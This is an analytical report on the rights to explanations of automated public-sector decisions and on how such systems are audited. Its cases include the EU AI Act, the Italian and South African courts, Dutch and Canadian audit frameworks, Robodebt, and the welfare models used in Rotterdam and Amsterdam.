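An agency usually relies on a statute that authorises the automation, and the GDPR leaves it to that statute to provide suitable safeguards. The GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or consent, as companies' automated decisions usually are. The CJEU's ruling on the right to an explanation probably applies to agencies too, because the right to meaningful information covers both kinds of decision and the GDPR's preamble includes an explanation among the safeguards that should exist "in any case". An agency could argue otherwise, since the court derived the right to an explanation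 partly from the right to contest. A legislature can also restrict the right to meaningful information, if the restriction is necessary and leaves the essence of the right intact.

The effect on the person also matters. A refusal of housing benefit clearly has legal effects. Selection for a review might not if the office finishes the review in two days. But a review that stops the rent money for six weeks probably affects the household significantly enough to count.

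An agency that buys its software should specify in the contract what information the supplier must provide. The agency owes the explanation even if only the supplier knows how the score is calculated, and under the ruling, it cannot cite the supplier's trade secrets as a complete answer.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. She makes this demand to the deployer, such as the benefits office, not the supplier. The right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical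 infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It should therefore be most useful when an official made the final decision with real help from software, a case that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover.

Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 did not mention a new date for it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the delay for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that had not yet started and were not postponed began to apply on 2 August.

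The right starts early but refers to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system legally belongs to that class until 2 December 2027. A claimant could reply that the legislators would have postponed the right too if they had wanted it to wait. Until a court decides, an office would be unwise to rely on the deployer's argument. The postponed sections also contain the logging duties and the supplier's duty to give the deployer usable instructions, so in the meantime an office may owe an explanation without any right under the Act to the material it needs.

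### Source code for the teachers of Italy

Italian courts faced these questions earlier, in disputes over software that the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools. In 2016, a teachers' union asked for the source code. The ministry offered a description of how the algorithm worked and objected that the code was not an administrative document and was protected by intellectual property law. The regional administrative court for Lazio ordered disclosure (judgment 3769/2017). The court reasoned that the program had in effect made the decision, so the code was part of the official file, and that a description could not give the union the same knowledge as the code.

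In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, required the administration to explain the legal rule behind an automated system's technical formula in terms that both citizens and judges can understand. Teachers had complained that software sent them to posts far from home without regard to the preferences they had listed, and nobody could show them how it had handled those preferences. The court did not object to automation itself. In judgment 8472/2019, it took a stricter position than the CJEU's case-by-case balance, holding that suppliers can't invoke confidentiality because a company that provides software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that goes with it.

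The demand for code is compatible with the CJEU's view that a formula is not enough. Few teachers could read the code without an explanation, but a teacher can use the plain-language rule to see that her own assignment broke it. An explanation given without the code may be wrong, and an expert working for a union can use the code to discover that the program ignored preferences.

The Italian approach suits fixed rules much better than trained models. A program that sorts teachers by rank and preference contains a rule that somebody can translate. The learned numbers in a scoring model were never a legal rule, and any translation of them would have to be an approximation like those LIME or SHAP produces. An administration that reads the Council of State literally might conclude that it can't use such a model to decide who gets what.

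### South Africa's test for income

Clear reasons are little help if the software applies the wrong legal test. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with almost no means. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software then checked their names against government databases and requested deposit totals from their banks. At the time of the case, anyone who received more than R624 in a month was over the limit.

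The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) found that the bank check treated every deposit as income. Judge Leonard Twala held that "income" means money a person receives regularly, from work or investments. Suppose a woman's cousin sends her R700 towards a funeral. Under the judge's definition, that money should not count, but the agency could still truthfully tell her that it refused her because R700 had entered her account and the limit was R624. An auditor who replayed the decision would find no discrepancy.

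Understanding the mistake would not have helped her much either, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. The government conceded that this made appeals too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the claimants' figure that 99% of appeals failed. If that figure is right, it may reflect this rule as much as the merits of the cases.

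Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People stayed on the records for student aid, tax or unemployment insurance after they stopped being active there, and the agency rejected them without asking why they were listed. The claimants cited researchers who had roughly estimated in 2021, before the 2022 rules, that the data were one to two years old and that this might wrongly exclude 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the 2022 rules came in. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software can't be the only cause.

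The judge also found that the government used the database check to exclude eligible people, and the bank check to reduce the number of beneficiaries and save money. He inferred these aims from the government's conduct, as he had no written record of them. The government kept using checks it knew were inaccurate, and it budgeted for 10.5 million people while estimating that 18.3 million qualified. The inference is open to dispute. The National Treasury maintained that the checks were there to prevent fraud and mistaken payments, and a government may keep a poor test because it has no better one. An auditor could have used the code and logs to measure the wrongful refusals, but not to settle this disagreement about purpose.

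The ruling rests mainly on the constitutional rights to equality and social security, not on a duty to explain each refusal. But the judge, quoting an earlier Constitutional Court decision, held that a government must explain why its policy is reasonable, including what it investigated and which alternatives it considered. These are reasons for having the system, and they could only come from records made before the first application.

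The outcome is still uncertain because the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 25 August 2026, has reserved judgment. GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reports that Judge Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex. Damons's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (2026) reports that the Treasury put the cost of an expanded grant at up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) adds that the court admitted Gaffley's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, to argue about the dangers of automated decisions. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the social development department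 has held back its plans for a permanent income grant until the judges rule.

### Should courts defer to an audit?

Caputo proposes that American courts should focus less on an agency's expertise and more on whether it has tested its software properly. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", and courts can't examine every decision these systems affect.

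Caputo's plan has three parts. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each system, and the dossier would become part of the record that a court reviews. A "material-model-change trigger" would identify updates that in effect amend a rule, so that an agency could not change policy by retraining a model unless it followed the procedure for an amendment. Under "deference to audit", a court would check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer to the agency if it had. Caputo expects this to save work because one evaluation can serve for many decisions.

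The plan, unlike a duty to write better letters, would give agencies a good reason to test their systems. The dossier would also preserve much of the evidence that is missing when someone asks why an office set a weight at 100.

The most serious objection is that an audit evaluates a system over many cases, but a claimant is asking about her own. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and an audit finds 98% of the decisions correct. The system might well pass, even though 2,000 people received wrong decisions. If each of them went to court, the judge would start by trusting the software because of its results in other people's cases. Reasons are meant to let a person show that her case is one of the exceptions, and the audit contains nothing about her case.

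Deference would also give the agency a reason to influence the audit standard, including which errors the auditor counts and how large a difference between groups is acceptable, because the standard would affect how closely courts look at its decisions. A clean report may mean little anyway, since the investigators in AuditBench often missed the planted behaviour even with the best additional tool. Caputo criticises courts for checking only that a paper trail exists, and they could treat an audit certificate the same way.

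A narrower version would avoid most of these objections. A court could accept a sound audit as evidence on general questions, such as whether the model predicts errors equally well for different groups, but give it no weight on whether a particular claimant's income was above the limit or whether the software applied the right definition of income. The South African software might have passed an audit of how accurately it added up bank deposits, but the judge would still have had to decide whether a deposit was income.

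## How are automated decisions in public administration audited today?

National audit offices, ombudsmen, regulators, suppliers and the agencies themselves all check automated government decisions, though only some of these checks are audits in the strict sense. They examine different material, and how far a judge should trust an audit depends on what the auditor examined.

| Instrument | Who does the work | What they mainly examine | Can it tell a claimant why? |
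|---|---|---|---|
| National audit | An independent audit office | Documents and security controls, sometimes the model | Not usually, because it covers whole systems |
| Impact assessment | The agency that will use the system | Its own answers to a questionnaire | No, but it can lead to a duty to explain |
| Public register | The agency | A short published description | No, though she may learn that software was involved |
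| Supplier's fact sheet | The company that sells the system | The company's own description | No |
| Complaint | An ombudsman or data protection authority | The file on one case, and sometimes the system | Sometimes, if the records exist |

### The Dutch audit framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit, or Algemene Rekenkamer, is the independent office that checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. When it began to study the government's algorithms in 2020, it found no single standard that covered them, so it developed one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) draws on data protection law, security standards and IT management rules to list the main risks, and gives auditors a question to ask about each. The questions cover five subjects:

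- **Governance and accountability:** does the algorithm have a clear purpose, and who is responsible for it?
- **Model and data:** did anyone record the reasons for the design, compare inputs with outputs, and guard against bias?
- **Privacy:** does the agency have a legal basis for using the data, and does it use more than it needs?
- **IT general controls:** who can enter the system or change it, and does the agency log what they do?
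- **Ethics:** do the answers to the other questions satisfy principles such as fairness and explainability?

An auditor who follows this list will ask about the objective, the system's behaviour and its logs. But many of the questions cover only whether the agency has defined, documented or checked something. The developers of the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, for example, could easily have shown that it had a clear purpose.

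The Court of Audit tried out the framework on three algorithms, without naming the agencies. One flagged problem applications without giving a reason, because the agency wanted its staff to investigate for themselves. This may discourage staff from simply agreeing with the software, but it also means they can't tell applicants why it flagged their applications.

In another case, the agency had not stored the data, to comply with privacy law. A supplier had checked the data before the algorithm ran, but the Court of Audit could not check them afterwards, so it could not establish whether the agency had followed the ethical principles.

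### Nine algorithms and six failures

For its 2021 study, the Court of Audit asked ministries to report their own algorithms. They listed 86 that made predictions or recommended actions. About a third of these made decisions automatically, and the Court concluded that this group did only simple administrative tasks with no effect on citizens. Yet a year later it examined four algorithms that could approve a housing benefit, a state pension, business support or a driver's medical fitness without an official's involvement. Self-reporting is therefore a weak basis for an audit, particularly as almost every ministry had admitted that it had no complete list of its algorithms.

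Those four were among nine algorithms that the Court of Audit tested for *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). It chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, so the results don't represent the government as a whole. The auditors answered the framework's questions for each algorithm and rated the remaining risk on twelve main elements, such as bias in the data and control over access. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any element.

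| Task | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Judge medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
| Match traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Alert municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Passed | |
| Assess housing benefit claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Assess state pension claims | Failed | IT controls |
| Assess claims for Covid business support | Failed | IT controls |
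| Predict where and when crime is likely | Failed | Several, including no check for bias |
| Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | Several, including weak agreements on outsourced work |
| Check the quality of passport photos | Failed | Several, including no view of how the software worked |

These ratings concern safeguards. An algorithm could fail without having made a wrong decision, or pass although some of its decisions were wrong.

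The most common fault was in the IT controls. Six organisations could not show that they let only the necessary staff access the algorithm and its data or change the algorithm. This affects any later attempt to explain a decision. If a benefits office doesn't know who could change its program, an auditor can't assume that the rules on file are the ones the office used to decide an earlier claim. The Court of Audit wanted organisations to log who had worked on an algorithm and what they had done. Such a log would help establish which rules applied, but unlike a decision log, it would contain nothing about the claimant.

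Most of the organisations had not checked for bias. The Court of Audit recommended comparing outcomes between groups. Without such comparisons, it couldn't rule out bias in some of the algorithms. The police system, for example, learned from past crime records, which might reflect where officers had patrolled most heavily.

Organisations also relied too much on error messages. If a claim drops out of a large batch without causing an error, nobody will notice unless they compare what went in with what came out. For the Covid support scheme, the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so it did not know whether its approvals and refusals were correct.

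### What the Dutch auditors could see

*Algoritmes getoetst* argues that algorithmic decisions are in principle more transparent than human ones, because instructions specify which data the algorithm uses and which aspects of the data it emphasizes. The auditors' experience partly supports this. They could usually inspect the models and could explain in outline how they worked.

However, the four algorithms that could make decisions were all technically simple. Three were decision trees, which reach a result through a series of fixed questions, and the fourth sorted applications by risk. The two complex systems in the audit, for passport photos and crime prediction, only supported staff. The auditors' success in understanding the decision-making algorithms is therefore little evidence that auditors could understand trained models that decide claims.

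The passport photo system shows that written instructions don't help an agency that can't see them. The National Office for Identity Data outsourced the software's development and management under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. It did not know which characteristics the software used to judge a photo and could not check whether the software still worked as intended. If the software rejected photos of people of one nationality more often than others, the office might not have been able to find out why.

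The Court of Audit also found that the organisations with decision-making algorithms gave applicants some insight into the reasoning, for instance by explaining the decision in a letter, and let them object. In the Covid scheme, the software could approve an application by itself but could not refuse one. It passed risky applications to an official with advice on what to look at, such as missing or contradictory information. With that advice, an official can give an applicant a much better answer than with a flag alone. Applicants get that answer from the agency, because the audit did not set out to explain individual cases.

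An audit office also depends on others to act on its findings. The Dutch state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own specialists whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems, and she was satisfied with their replies. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and said the responsible minister should ask both organisations to deal with the risks.

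The tax administration had used a risk model to choose benefit applications for manual checks, and the data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. The Court of Audit initially selected this model for audit but dropped it because the administration had stopped using it in July 2020. Limiting audits to current systems makes sense if the aim is to reduce future harm, but it doesn't help people who still want to know why an old system singled them out.

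### Shared guidance and a larger count

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have written a joint white paper on auditing machine learning. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, draws on pilot audits, ordinary software audits and research, and includes a catalogue for auditors. It warns that developers often focus on improving a numerical measure of performance and may neglect legality, transparency and fairness. An auditor who adopted the developers' measure as the standard could neglect them too.

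*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in the INTOSAI Journal of the international association of audit offices, points out that AI models are usually part of larger IT systems, so audits need to cover those systems too. This helps explain why so much of the Dutch framework deals with passwords and access rights. The Norwegian audit office, Riksrevisjonen, used both documents for its own list of questions, *Attachment 3 framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which notes that the Dutch framework also covers simpler algorithms.

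When Britain's National Audit Office published its guidance, *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, it wrote that it was not coming across many machine-learning models used in decisions, although it expected to see more.

The Dutch Court of Audit followed up with a wider survey in October 2024. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, including 120 in regular use and 167 experiments. Government organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half the systems.

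The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the surveyed organisations classed most of their systems as "minimal risk". The court warned that such systems could still violate privacy or put people at an unfair disadvantage. Since the EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems, an agency that classifies its own software has a reason to choose a lower risk category. Such a survey can identify systems that need a closer look, but it can't establish how they reach their decisions.

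### How Canada scores a system

Canada relies mainly on a self-assessment that an agency completes before it starts using a system. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems (Das, Tessono and colleagues, *Bureaucratic Silences*, 2026).

The assessment is a questionnaire with two kinds of question. The first kind concerns risk, such as how the system works, what data it uses, and how seriously a decision could affect someone's rights, health or income. The answers earn points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, is the raw impact score $R$. The second kind concerns safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality, and produces a mitigation score $M$, also a percentage. Good safeguards reduce the final score $S$:

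$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 80\% \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \geq 80\% \end{cases}$$

A final score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. The Directive lets software decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Requirements for outside review and approval also get stricter at higher levels. At Levels III and IV, an agency that refuses someone a benefit must include a meaningful explanation with the decision.

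Suppose the benefits office were a Canadian agency and its software had a raw score of 55%. With a mitigation score of 79%, the system would stay at Level III, which requires a human decision. Raising the mitigation score by one point, to 80%, would lower the final score to about 47%, which is Level II, and the office could then let the software decide alone. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the mitigation score is based on the office's own answers to a questionnaire about them.

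The assessment examines only these answers, but the Directive also requires agencies to test for bias before launch, monitor results, record the system's decisions, and keep the right to access and test software they buy. An agency that meets these requirements should have much of the evidence it needs to answer a claimant. The Dutch passport office lacked that kind of access to its supplier's software.

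Outsiders can't easily tell how well agencies comply. Das and colleagues cite research that found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4%). The missing assessments don't prove that agencies broke the rules, because the Directive covers only systems used in administrative decisions and has exceptions.

### Public registers

A register is a published list of the algorithms that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to create one. The United Kingdom has a national template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. For each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, a department describes its purpose, its data, how it works, what staff do with its output, and its risks. An entry could help a claimant work out what to ask, but it contains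 nothing about her case.

The Netherlands opened a national register at the end of 2022. In a 2024 survey, the Court of Audit found only 5% of the government's AI systems listed there, according to DutchNews. It is also hard to decide what belongs in a register. According to *Netherlands* (2026), a journal article on Dutch law, no Dutch statute defines automated administrative decisions, while many policy documents give their own definitions or categories. A department that regards its decision tree as ordinary software may not think to register it.

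Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. Das and colleagues analysed every entry. They counted features such as the developer, the intended users and the use of personal information, then coded the descriptions by hand for information about the algorithm, the administrative process and staff judgement. The first author did the initial coding and discussed it with the other three, so the counts are firmer evidence than the interpretations. The study did not examine the systems themselves or how people used them.

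The entries for 24.4% of the systems did not specify the data practices, and many others gave only a vague source, such as "internal documents". Few entries explained how agencies trained their staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many described sorting or summarising without mentioning that the software could make mistakes.

The register lists government employees as the primary users of about 86% of the systems, but "primary users" are the people who operate a system, who may not be the people it affects. For example, border officers use a name-matching tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the results, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads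 to a search.

They also searched the register for Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, and found no system of that name. The department may have left it out or described it under another name. Either way, an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news would not find it by searching for the name.

Das and colleagues conclude that registers can offer "visibility without contestability". This fairly describes the Canadian entries, but a register can still be useful as a starting point. A journalist can request the documents behind an entry, and an audit office can use the list to choose systems to examine. The Dutch Court of Audit had no such list in 2021 and had to ask the ministries.

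### What suppliers tell public buyers

Agencies that buy software often have to rely on the supplier's description of it. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, has written the "FactSheet", a form with 23 open questions for suppliers. More than 300 public organisations use it. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

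Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), then settled their disagreements. Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score for this. The answers about training data received the lowest score on 22 forms. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

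Performance test results were just as scarce. The form asked for them, but 21 of the 39 suppliers reported none, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without a figure. No supplier reported a test on publicly available data, which would have let buyers compare products.

Even an accuracy figure may be of little use by itself. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a company reported the same figure for software that looks for overpayments in benefit claims. If one claim in ten contains an overpayment, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. The benefits office would also need to know how many overpayments the software found, how many correct claims it flagged, and which claims the company used for the test.

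The interviews help explain the poor answers. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, and suppliers saw them as a chance to advertise but also worried about competitors and legal risk. Some buyers weren't looking for technical detail either, and one said she didn't care how a program worked as long as it solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, which doesn't show whether the answers are true or useful.

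Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in the forms as a basis for conversation. A vague answer shows a buyer what to ask next. For example, if a supplier says it controls bias through "mandatory human review", the buyer can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. The study covers few suppliers, and the researchers took part in the coalition's meetings, which gave them a good view of the process but made them less independent. Still, the gaps they found are clear enough that a buyer should not accept a completed form as proof that a system works.

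### Ombudsmen and data protection authorities

Ombudsmen and data protection authorities can begin with a single person's complaint. They can ask the agency for her file, compare the stated reason with the records, and find out what the official did with the software's output. If the decision log is good, they may be able to explain the decision to her. They can also use many complaints to review government practice more generally.

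The Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman, published a review of automated decisions in public administration in November 2024. The ombudsman warned that human involvement in partly automated decisions can be missing or a mere formality, and that public bodies do not always provide the information about their algorithms that French law requires. These are faults in the process around the software, and an investigator can often establish them from files and interviews without testing a model.

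A data protection authority can also examine a system and decide whether it broke the law, as the Dutch authority did with the tax administration's use of nationality. But a ruling on one system may not change the rest of government. According to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the authority's annual report for 2023 found that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Algorithms and discrimination still made up most of the authority's work.

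Audits that rely on complaints also miss many of the people affected. A claimant whose payment arrives six weeks late may assume the office is short-staffed. Unless she learns from a letter or a register that software chose her claim for review, she has no reason to ask an ombudsman why it did.

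## What have audits of welfare and employment systems found, and did they show why?

Investigators have examined welfare and employment software in several countries. They usually found what had gone wrong across many cases, but less often why the software treated a particular person as it did. What they could learn depended mostly on the material they had.

| System | What investigators could see | What exposed the fault | Did they learn the cause of individual decisions? |
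|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | The rule, and later internal documents | Comparing the rule with benefits law | Yes |
| Childcare benefits model, Netherlands | The tax administration's files | A regulator's check of the inputs | Only in part |
| Welfare fraud model, Rotterdam | The model and its training data | Running test cases | Yes, for the scores |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Everything, because the city built it | A pilot with real applications | Yes, for the scores |
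| Job placement service, Barcelona | Five years of records, but not the search software | Comparing groups at each stage | No |
| Benefit advances model, United Kingdom | A partly censored summary | The department's own group comparisons | No |
| Aged-care assessment tool, Australia | Complaints, the law and the department's files | Complaints and legal analysis | Seldom |

### Robodebt's average fortnight

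Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software compared the income people had declared to the welfare agency with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records usually covered a whole year. The software therefore divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

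Suppose a benefit pays 600 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 200. A woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She is entitled to the full 600 each time. But her annual income is 26,000, so the software assumes that she earned 1,000 in each fortnight, and calculates this debt:

$$13 \times \big[600 - (600 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 200))\big] = 13 \times 400 = 5{,}200$$

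Averaging a claimant's income over the year can wrongly assign her a debt even when she reported her income correctly. An auditor can find this error without seeing any claimant's file, because averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings stay the same all year, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed.

In iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that took office in 2022, said Robodebt "was all about relying on one fact", the difference between declared and averaged income. He said it automated the entire process, from matching data to sending the debt notice. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier.

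In 2019, the Australian government conceded in court that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. A federal judge later put the total of such debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. Because the software applied the same rule to every case, anyone with a person's income records could work out exactly how it had calculated that person's debt.

The scheme ran for years even though its rule was easy to understand. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would conflict with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and criticised how the agency treated people, but did not conclude that averaging was unlawful. The rule was enough to explain the debts, but a royal commission that reported in 2023 needed emails, legal advice and public testimony to find out why officials used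 it despite the lawyers' warning.

A change in the law can also make a programmed rule unlawful. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports on the software that enforces the obligations of Australian job seekers. In 2022, Parliament required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but two agencies failed to update the system. It kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, affecting 9,642 people, and the agencies failed to catch the problem in their quality checks for more than two years.

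If those checks tested whether the software followed its specification, they could not have found the fault, because the specification was out of date. The Ombudsman found it by comparing the software with the amended law. The comparison explained why each cancellation was unlawful, but it couldn't show who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. The employment department has to review every case to find out.

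### Two Dutch risk models

Errors in a risk model are harder to find because the model seldom contains a single line that an auditor can compare with a statute. The Dutch tax administration's model for childcare benefit applications is one example. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government presented the model as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective scores.

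In 2020 the data protection authority found from the tax administration's files that the model discriminated by nationality. A particular family could not learn from this finding how much their nationality had contributed to their score. The official who received a flagged application got no explanation of the score either.

O'Sullivan writes that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and that the model treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. The model can explain only part of the scandal, though his essay makes it sound like the main cause. The model selected families for checks. Officials then decided who had broken the rules, and the tax administration often reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake or a missing payment. A family would have needed to know about that policy, as well as the model's score, to understand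 why it owed tens of thousands of euros.

In Rotterdam, outsiders were able to run the city's welfare model themselves. From 2017 to 2021, the city used it to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and called in those with the highest scores for investigation. The city stopped using it after its court of audit warned that the model could produce biased results. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED then obtained the model and its training data, which covered more than 12,000 past investigations.

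The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of the person. The journalists entered invented welfare recipients, changed their characteristics, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Because the model combined hundreds of decision trees, the same characteristic could raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on their other characteristics.

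An investigator with the model and a person's data could find out which details had put that person near the top of the ranking. But the test cases could not show why those details were linked to rule-breaking in the training data. Women with children may have made more mistakes on their forms, or caseworkers may have investigated them more thoroughly. To distinguish between these explanations, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of recipients with equal care.

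### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city hoped the model would treat people more equally than caseworkers did and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations.

The developers used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality and sex. They chose a model that adds up a separate contribution for each characteristic, so a caseworker could see what had raised an applicant's score. They trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations, then compared how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers changed the weights of the training cases until this difference had largely disappeared.

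In 2023, the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the other direction, and Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than other applicants. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city abandoned the project that November.

As designed, the fairness tests had measured how the model treated the people in the old data. New applicants may have differed from the people whom caseworkers had investigated. The reweighting may also have moved errors from one group to another. A sample of 1,600 applications contains few wrongly flagged people in each group, so some of the difference could have been due to chance. The pilot showed that the city could not rely on its earlier results, but it did not show which of these explanations was right.

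The model was simple enough for the city to explain any applicant's high score, but this did not help the city predict how the model's errors would be distributed across groups. The training target also left out the burden of an investigation on an honest applicant, although reducing that burden was one of the city's aims.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates that advised the city had objected to the project from the start because its members did not want an algorithm to treat applicants as suspects. O'Sullivan argues more generally that equal error rates do not justify a system whose purpose is unfair, such as the mass surveillance of poor people. A fairness test can't settle that dispute because it doesn't assess the system's purpose. The test is still useful to people who accept some checks on benefit claims, since they have good reason to care who gets wrongly accused.

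### Five years of job placements in Barcelona

The systems discussed so far all produced a result that investigators could compare with a rule or a person's true circumstances. A job placement service is harder to audit because several people and programs influence who gets an interview. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. She had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

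The agency's analysts search for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit divides their work into seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer sends in a vacancy | A documented check of its requirements |
| 2 | The agency gives it to one analyst | Any way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst turns it into search terms | The search terms |
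| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | The filters chosen, and the platform's ranking method |
| 5 | TalentClue returns some of the profiles | A record of the people it left out |
| 6 | The analyst chooses a shortlist | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic records of the results |

Women made up 51.5% of the service's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result is uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect information on what happened after it sent out a shortlist.

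Larger differences appeared when Galdón-Clavell compared how often candidates reached the shortlist for different kinds of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

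Two of these ratios are below the four-fifths benchmark from American employment practice, which has no legal force in Spain. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reached a shortlist, the widest gap between the sexes of any age group.

An auditor can narrow down where a difference arose by comparing stages. Before anyone drew up a shortlist, the vacancies matched with women's profiles already had a lower average minimum salary (€16,492) than those matched with men's (€17,639). Women's tendency to work in lower-paid sectors did not fully explain the gap, since it remained within 15 of the 20 sectors. The gap must have arisen from the candidates' profiles, the analysts' search terms, the platform, or some combination of these.

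Another difference arose when analysts shortlisted candidates from TalentClue's matches. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, including energy, and rose in healthcare. These changes seem to come more from the analysts' choices than from TalentClue's search, because the search had already matched these women. But the records did not include candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, so the analysts may have had good reasons that an auditor could not see.

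Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't account for the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people with. That seems too strong, since a candidate's profile may reflect the hours and kind of work she wants, and the audit later lists applicants' characteristics among the possible causes.

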